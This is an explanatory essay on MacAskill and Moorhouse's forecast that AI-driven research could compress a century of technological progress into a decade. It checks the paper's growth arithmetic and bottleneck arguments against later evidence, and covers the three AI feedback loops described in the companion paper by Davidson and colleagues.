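# MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" and the three feedback loops in AI progress

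## What does the paper claim, and what would "a century in a decade" mean?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse about what would follow if artificial intelligence took over scientific research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid and sustained rise in AI capabilities once AI is improving AI. The paper's central forecast is that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare now for the decisions they would have to make in such a decade.

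The research organisation Forethought published the paper on 11 March 2025 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in June. MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The online essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a friendly summary of the paper, describes Forethought as a group trying to navigate a world that AI has transformed. Its staff include Tom Davidson, formerly a senior research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

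Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) published a companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, six days after the first. The two are easy to confuse because they share an author and have similar titles. Davidson did the original thinking for the companion, and MacAskill and then Hadshar helped later. It is about AI progress itself, and distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI could help to make still better AI: software, chip technology and chip production. MacAskill and Moorhouse write mostly about how AI progress would affect everything else. They name only the software loop, citing the companion for it, though they also note that producing more chips and electricity would feed back into AI.

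### The view they oppose

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. On this view, the future depends entirely on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If alignment fails, humanity permanently loses control of its future, and if it succeeds, the aligned superintelligence solves the remaining problems. Working today on, say, the law of outer space would then have little point, because either humans could no longer apply it or a superintelligence would draft a better version.

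MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument has four steps, each of which could fail separately. First, AI systems become good enough to do research in place of people. Second, research effort, which the supply of skilled humans has always limited, grows enormously, and technology advances faster as a result. Third, the new technologies and ideas raise what the paper calls grand challenges, developments whose handling significantly changes how good the future is expected to be, and these arrive faster than institutions designed for slower change can respond. Fourth, some preparation cannot wait for superintelligence, because some challenges will come before it and some solutions will no longer be available by then. For example, rival powers have reason to sign a deal to share the benefits of AI only while neither knows who will come out ahead.

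This last step in the argument separates MacAskill and Moorhouse from the all-or-nothing view. Someone could accept all their forecasts and still think only alignment is worth working on, if they expected aligned AI to arrive in time and the right people to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the risk of an AI takeover still gets too little attention, but they cover it only briefly because others have written about it at length.

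### From Good to Amodei

The phrase "intelligence explosion" is sixty years older than the paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make.

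Many have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", as Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which recasts Good's idea as a question about returns on investment. It asks how much more ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. Quotations sometimes drop the end of Good's sentence, which says the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge kept it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. This condition is an early form of the alignment problem, and it comes close to the all-or-nothing view, because Good's passage leaves people nothing further to invent once they have a docile machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Good here, since they think people would still have a good deal to do and could get it wrong.

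Good's passage also has no timetable, and it is about machines that design machines, with nothing on medicine or physics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast much closer to the paper's in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century".

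Amodei bases his guess on what makes science slow. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, accounts for over half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists first came across CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. This suggests that a shortage of talent was limiting progress. But experiments still take time, and some have to wait for the results of others, so Amodei is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year, though he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten.

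Amodei offered all this as an informed guess about biology and extended it to neuroscience. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow his phrase "country of geniuses" for their conclusion, broaden the claim to technology as a whole, and try to derive it from measured growth rates and a standard economic model of research.

### The century after 1925, in ten years

To illustrate the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that what people discovered, built and thought up between 1925 and 2025, from penicillin and game theory to the internet, had all arrived by 1935. In this version, something that happened twenty years after 1925 happens two years after it. People first walk on the moon in mid-1929 instead of 1969. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb in early 1927. The paper puts that gap at around 200 days, though a tenth of the real interval, December 1938 to July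 1945, is nearer 240. The Second World War lasts about seven months. In any four years of the 1930s, the number of transistors on a chip multiplies a millionfold.

People also have a tenth of the time to make decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in October 1962, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy settles on a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to argue against launching a nuclear torpedo from a submarine whose captain wrongly believes that war has begun. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average.

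To suggest that a faster Cuban missile crisis would have changed people's decisions, and not just sped them up, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations. He thought that a 24-hour deadline would have produced a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". His comment is relevant because 24 hours is close to the 31 hours the crisis would have lasted at ten times the speed. But it is one participant's recollection of one crisis, which is weak support for a general claim about haste and judgement, even if the claim is plausible.

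The 31-hour crisis is somewhat misleading if taken literally. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, if everything ran ten times faster, including people's thinking, the same events would happen sooner and history would follow the same course. The example is frightening only because the reader imagines people still working at normal speed. But in that case the crisis would last longer than 31 hours, because much of its length depended on how long it took committees to argue, leaders to exchange letters and ships to cross an ocean. A technological speed-up would instead shorten the time between one upheaval and the next. Calvin Coolidge served a full presidential term from March 1925 to March 1929. On the compressed calendar, fission, the hydrogen bomb, the double helix, Sputnik and the missile crisis would all fall within that term, with no presidential election in between at which voters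 could choose someone who understood these developments.

### Why uneven acceleration matters more than speed

The paper's second version of the thought experiment avoids this problem. In it, technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its real pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of sixteen hours and forty minutes. The comparison works because speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down whatever doesn't speed up with it. People would have had the same number of inventions to absorb, but a tenth of the hours in which to read about them, argue, pass laws and notice their mistakes.

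Human thinking and learning would most obviously lag behind a faster pace of change, followed by institutions, because many follow fixed schedules. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively suggest that this was partly because of a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. That notice period is a minor nuisance at the ordinary pace of change, but at ten times that pace, as much would change in 15 days as now changes in five months.

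AI could speed up decisions as well as invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain the bottleneck, and they expect the usual method of learning from mistakes over a lifetime to be too slow. How far they are right depends on how much people let AI systems decide for them, which would ease the bottleneck but raise a different worry about who is in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress is harder to steer than slow progress, not that it is worse.

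Research would accelerate unevenly. Fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, would speed up more than those that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. "A century" is therefore an average over fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the total could reach a century's worth even if medicine made no progress, so long as other fields advanced enough. Such a decade would look rather different from a sped-up twentieth century.

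### What exactly the forecast covers

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" to mean new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their list for the last century includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the oral contraceptive and existentialism. Such a broad definition suits their purpose, since a new political doctrine can disrupt the world as much as a new weapon, but it makes the claim hard to measure, because there is no agreed way to count theorems and vaccines on one scale. Their benchmark is the progress that would occur by 2125 if it continued at roughly the rate of the past hundred years. They suspect that "a century in a decade" may be an understatement.

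The decade begins soon after human-AI parity, rather than in 2025. Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. The effects on technology could lag by a few more years. To identify when parity has been reached, the paper uses a measure called AI research effort, which is the research work done by all running AI systems, expressed as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Because these researchers are remote, the measure covers thinking but not physical laboratory work.

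AI research effort grows as developers run more copies of their models and as the models improve. Part of that growth comes from effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a doubling of hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4 took very roughly 10,000 times as much raw computation to train as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute.

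MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity in two ways, and AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second. In a footnote, AI reaches parity when it adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the main text, AI reaches parity when AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive research work that humans can. Suppose software did half of every researcher's job instantly. Output would double, which satisfies the footnote's definition, but more of the same software would add nothing because people would still have to do the other half. A forecast of explosive growth after parity therefore needs the main text's definition.

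In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and fairly likely within years, so the decade they describe could start anytime from the late 2020s to the 2040s. They thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century, and said it "may well begin within a decade". They also said progress could stall, leaving AI only as important as the personal computer or the internet. They made a further judgement that a century of progress in a decade is also "more likely than not", assuming the world keeps scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down. The two probabilities multiply, so someone who put 60 percent on an explosion this century, and 60 percent on a century in a decade if the explosion happens, would put only 36 percent on both.

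## Does the arithmetic support a century of progress in ten years?

The supply of human researchers, adjusted for skill, grows by at most 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in early 2025 AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year. If it kept growing at close to that rate after matching human research effort, it would soon far exceed it. The forecast then depends on how much new technology the extra effort would produce.

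### From chips to research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse get 25 by multiplying two yearly growth factors. Developers were using about 4.5 times as much compute each year in their largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these made effective training compute grow somewhat more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies a year later. Inference compute, the total compute available for running models, was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies that could be run grew by ten times 2.5, or 25.

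Falling prices give some support to the first factor. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about four cents per million tokens, so the price fell roughly tenfold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. This compares growth rates, not amounts. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, while human effort grows 4 percent a year. The ratio would be 600 even if AI did almost no research. It also depends on how growth is measured. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so in doublings the ratio is closer to 80.

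The figure of 25 could be too low, because developers can use better training to make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. If research is at all like that, counting copies leaves out much of the gain.

For the decade after parity, though, the paper's conservative case assumes much slower growth. Power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement enough to sustain a feedback loop. Algorithms get 2.5 times better each year and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (It is a little odd that power shortages stop the growth of training runs but not of inference, although developers can spread copies of a model over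 many sites more easily than a single training run.) In the aggressive case, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and ends up a hundred trillion times larger.

### From research effort to technology

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which the paper measures by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At the paper's value of 0.75, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68 percent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At 2.4, each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces about a fifth as much growth. Both values follow economists'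 work on the period from 1930 to 2015, but λ is largely an assumption, because the data make it hard to distinguish duplicated work from harder problems.

If effort grows 4 percent a year, technology in this model eventually grows 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4), or about 3.5-fold over a century. So "a century in a decade" means that productivity rises about 3.5-fold in ten years.

Suppose research progressed ten times faster from the first day. S^0.75 would have to rise tenfold, which takes 21.5 times the effort. Ideas would then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would have to grow 40 percent a year, instead of 4, to hold that pace. Over ten years, that growth would multiply effort by another 29, for a total factor of about 620. Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, a thousandfold rise over the decade.

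The conservative case has ten thousand times more growth in effort than a century of progress in ten years requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that it would raise productivity about 50-fold, the equivalent of more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Integrating their equation directly gives slightly less: 33-fold and 280 years if total effort starts at the human level, or 41-fold and nearly 300 years if AI has already doubled it. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because the extra effort yields only about three times the required progress in any of these cases. Large errors in the AI forecasts therefore change the model's result little, but the result is quite sensitive to anything that changes the exponents.

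### Errors and doubtful steps in the effort estimate

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" misstates one of its figures. After allowing for physical limits, it puts the required growth in AI effort at 10,000-fold and compares this with a "ten billion-fold" increase in the conservative case, but its table for that case gives ten million. The margin is therefore still large, but it is a factor of a thousand rather than a million.

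A footnote weakens the argument more because its reasoning contradicts the main text, where doubling effective training compute halves running costs. Developers get the most from a training budget by scaling a model's size and its training data together. A model half the size costs half as much to run, but it also needs half the data, so it takes a quarter of the computation to train. Halving running costs is then equivalent to a fourfold gain in training efficiency. On this reading, the 10,000-fold improvement in algorithms in the conservative case makes models only 100 times cheaper to run. With a thousandfold growth in inference compute, AI effort rises 100,000-fold over the decade, just ten times the increase the authors say they need.

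The price data support the more generous ratio, though they compare one company's launch price with the price of a later, much smaller model, and prices include profit margins. The conservative case also assumes that training compute doesn't grow, which is a problem if some better algorithms only help, or are only discovered, at larger scales of training. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises this possibility and notes that algorithmic progress might then be much slower without growth in training compute.

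### What if experiments can't keep up?

The equation assumes that research requires only thought. But researchers also need laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to run, and AI copies don't directly supply any of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and add physical inputs to the model, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, a century of progress in a decade would take roughly 7,400 times the cognitive effort, close to the 10,000 times they adopt.

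In that version, more thinking can still always make up for a lack of experiments, though at a worsening rate. Phil Trammell suggested a more pessimistic variant to the authors. AI researchers would first do the work that can be done in parallel, leaving mostly experiments that have to be run one after another. Each doubling of effort would then add a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Even if ideas got no harder to find, a ten million-fold increase in effort would raise growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent a year. The authors concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on this model. The result is a little worse than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold a year, growth averages about 10.6 percent, and the decade produces some 70 years of progress.

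Economists have a stronger version of the same worry. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, even an unlimited supply of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy with an elasticity below 1 and call the scarce tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

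Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, March 2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that figure held for thought and experiment, with the same weights as before, even infinite AI thinking would raise total research effort only about 17-fold while physical inputs stayed fixed. Progress would start about eight times faster than now, then slow as ideas got harder to find.

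The table applies the authors' equation, or Trammell's replacement for it, to the decade after parity. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure assumes that total effort starts at the human level, and the higher figure assumes that AI has already doubled it.

| Assumptions | Growth in AI research effort | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case, thought alone | 10 million-fold | 280–300 |
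| Running costs halve only when training efficiency quadruples | 100,000-fold | 175–195 |
| Physical inputs matter (weight 0.3) but don't grow | 10 million-fold | 170–185 |
| Costlier conversion and fixed physical inputs together | 100,000-fold | 103–115 |
| Trammell's variant, ideas no harder to find | 10 million-fold | 70–76 |
| Elasticity of 0.7, fixed physical inputs | Unlimited | About 40 |

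The fourth row uses only assumptions from the paper's footnotes, and it leaves almost no margin. More optimistic AI forecasts would restore the margin, since the aggressive case gives about 250 years of progress under the same two assumptions. They would not change the last row, where AI effort is already infinite.

The answer depends heavily on whether physical inputs would stay fixed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why they wouldn't. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiment. People whose thinking AI had replaced could work in laboratories, and robots could later join them. All of these would increase useful experimental capacity. With an elasticity of 0.7, that capacity would have to grow by about 55 percent a year, or nearly eightyfold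 over the decade, to produce a century of progress in ten years. Better design and simulation might supply much of that growth in chemistry or materials science. It is harder to see how they would for drugs that have to be tested in people, at least without a large expansion of physical production.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that fast fields can make up for slow ones, since a century of progress is an average across fields. This fits poorly with their decision to measure technology by productivity. As they note, a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, and its later gains then count for less. Their reply works better for the broad list of ideas and inventions in the thought experiment than for the A in the equation.

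### Is research even the right place to look?

Erdil and Barnett have a more basic objection. They estimate that research and development accounts for about half of the growth in American total factor productivity since 1988, and only a fifth of the growth in output per hour of work. The rest comes from sources such as more capital, better management and learning on the job. In the equation, all productivity growth comes from researchers, so by Erdil and Barnett's estimates it overstates what extra research alone would do.

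They also doubt that AI would automate science first. An official American survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that abstract reasoning was enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The top task was following safety procedures with toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over a large share of ordinary work. The task ratings are their own judgements and are weak evidence about mathematicians, but they seem right that AI would take over much ordinary work before it could fully automate any laboratory science.

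This undermines the forecast less than it seems to. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could make the economy grow perhaps ten or more times faster than today. If robots and AI spread through the economy before they take over research, laboratories can expand along with the cognitive work, which eases the bottleneck. The century of progress would probably come later and with more warning, after years of visible upheaval in the labour market.

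Jones and Tonetti also disagree with the forecast mainly about timing. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation arrives too late even in the fastest scenario, where growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, and expects at least 30 percent by then. The model takes its pace of automation from the past, partly through estimates that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT and themselves call "heroic". It is therefore weaker evidence about how long automation will stay partial than about the disappointing growth that partial automation produces, for which it is good evidence.

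AI research offers an early test, with computation playing the role that laboratories play in other fields. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of work done by AI. Davidson argues that this rules out strong bottleneck views, because research labour had accelerated and the supply of computation had not. He adds that computation could still become a bottleneck later. A doubling is compatible even with the last row of the table, where progress is eight times faster at first and then slows.

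### Has parity come closer?

The forecast that parity was fairly likely within years relied on one trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach in three to six years. An early reader who thought this was a crux of the paper noticed that the cited METR study had not yet been published.

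Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and that rate held up in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which compared old and revised sets of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. They put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At the new rate, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, around 167 hours, in the second half of 2027 instead of 2029.

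The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, some tenfold increases in the horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

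A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. METR's longest tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace if it stays constant, but Naam finds that it is growing.

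The inputs to AI research effort have also grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, twice the paper's figure. Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates growth in the capacity to run AI agents up to mid-2026 and expects it to slow. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, the paper's method applied to these estimates gives growth in AI effort of over 120-fold a year. The less favorable conversion in the footnote gives about 24-fold, almost exactly the paper's original figure.

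### Which fields have sped up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that fields which advance by reasoning would progress faster than those that depend on experiments, and 2026 has borne this out. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in a form that a computer could check, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month earlier, Insilico Medicine had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs found with the help of AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. About three such waits would fit one after another in a decade, however many drugs are in trials at once.

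Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a more sweeping view in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He told an International Monetary Fund audience in October that the singularity had begun and that science as a whole would speed up. His examples are at very different stages. In mathematics he cites results, and in biology he cites viruses that researchers designed with AI and drugs still in trials. In robotics he cites machines that are increasingly able to run laboratory equipment. The robotics matters most for the forecast because it affects whether the number of experiments can grow along with the amount of thinking.

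The measured effect of AI on scientific output has been much smaller so far. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a finding that scientists who used AI in 2024 published about 30 percent more papers than similar scientists who didn't, with no loss of quality. This is far below a tenfold increase, but paper counts are a poor measure of progress, and the finding covers scientists using early tools, not AI that could replace them.

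Software should be an easy case because it needs no laboratory. Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Before code is released, people still have to review it, integrate it with other work and decide whether it is worth shipping. AI at full parity could take over most of those steps. But downloads did not rise to match, which suggests a limit outside research, in how much new software people want or have time to adopt.

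## What are the three feedback loops, and could they make AI progress accelerate?

MacAskill and Moorhouse project growth in AI research effort mostly by extending past trends in algorithms and chips. In the companion paper, Davidson and colleagues ask what happens to those trends once AI does the work behind them. They distinguish three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, because these would start at different times and leave different people in control.

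### What AI would take over, and in what order

In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering work at the companies that build it. It improves training algorithms, produces training data and finds ways to get more out of a model once it is trained. These gains go into the next model, which does the same work better. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although improvements made after training can arrive much faster. Partly because of this delay, Davidson and colleagues think it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, a possibility Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

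In the chip technology loop, AI does the cognitive work of research at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Existing factories then produce more powerful chips, which developers can use to train better models and run more copies. Production of a new design can begin within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that factories need roughly a year to make as many chips as they had made in all previous years combined.

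The chip production loop needs robots to mine the raw materials and to build and run the factories. AI would gain from having more chips. Building a new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate training data from their own workflows. Chip research is harder for AI to learn because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and checking an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed slowly.

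A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion adds chip research, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production as well. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion on its own, one of the other two explosions could still happen, though it would probably be less sudden.

### When does a loop speed up?

Automating research gives progress an initial boost. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. Once AI does the research, better AI also increases research input. If r is above 1, doubling the input more than doubles the output, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the initial boost fades.

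Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to the quality of AI software, that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1 in the growth equation), and that the first doubling takes three months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, and software becomes a thousand times better in about 19 months. At r = 0.4, each doubling takes about 2.8 times as long as the one before, so the second takes eight and a half months, the third two years and the fourth nearly six years.

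In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r for software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they cannot rule out either acceleration or slowdown. Epoch AI found similar values, from 0.8 to 3.5, across several areas of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised.

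These are high values by the standards of research in general. The economy-wide equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use implies an r of only about 0.31 (0.75 ÷ 2.4), so AI software would have to respond to research roughly four times as strongly as technology overall. There is a precedent in chips, where each doubling of research input has produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar, although the figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled and would fall as chips approached physical limits. For chip production, r should be close to 1 even without new technology, since doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. Scarce materials could lower it, and better robots would raise it.

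The table gives Davidson and colleagues' rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated each kind of work.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds for this loop alone | Odds with the earlier loops included | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 75% | 6 |
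| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 5 |

The combined odds are higher because the loops reinforce each other. Effective compute is the product of better software and better hardware, so their returns add up. Two loops that each have an r of 0.6 would fade on their own but accelerate together. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the 90 percent is not the authors' overall probability of an accelerating full-stack explosion.

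### How far could it go?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about twelve orders of magnitude more efficient before it hit physical limits (their summary says thirteen). The first five would make AI training as efficient as human learning, and the other seven would go beyond it. Chips could improve by two orders of magnitude with today's technology, and by six if they approached Landauer's limit, the physical minimum for the energy ordinary computing uses. Building more chips could add another five with energy captured on Earth, and nine more if people captured all the sun's output. In recent years, three orders of magnitude have been enough for an advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone would have room for four such advances.

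The seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain are especially uncertain. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), research fellow James Tillman doubts a similar estimate based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

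The room for growth affects how fast progress becomes as well as how far it goes. In the example with r = 1.2, progress is only about three times as fast after software has improved by three orders of magnitude as it was at the start. After twelve orders of magnitude, it is a hundred times as fast, and software doubles about once a day. Davidson and colleagues consider a doubling time of about a day conceivable as a theoretical maximum speed. Developers can make some improvements to a trained model within a day, and fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. Neither example shows that a whole industry could keep up that pace.

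### Three scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three paths that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research aren't enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, and years later effective compute is doubling every few months or faster. In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion ends after software gains about three orders of magnitude, and further progress is then delayed until more chips and factories are built. In the rapid scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the hardware loops enough that there is no noticeable pause.

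The authors say that strategists have paid little attention to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. These scenarios would leave more time to react and would change who holds power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly a single company. An AI-technology explosion would give some leverage to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale, so China and the Gulf states would probably play a larger part.

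The chip production loop is closely related to what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained speed-up of physical production once AI and robots replace human labour. The industrial explosion covers all goods, not just chips and what goes into them. The pace of growth depends on how quickly a robot pays for itself. If a robot earns enough in a year to buy a second one, and its owner reinvests everything, the number of robots can double every year and grow a thousandfold in a decade. If payback took ten years, the number would only about double in a decade.

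An industrial explosion would supply the laboratories and equipment that research might otherwise lack, which supports the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case leaves out the software loop, and Moorhouse said on the forum LessWrong that the forecast doesn't depend on it.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop the software loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but in a software explosion the number of AI researchers soars while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Davidson and Houlden's estimate makes some allowance for this, because their model holds computing power for experiments constant. Whether it allows enough depends on how easily more thinking can replace more experiments.

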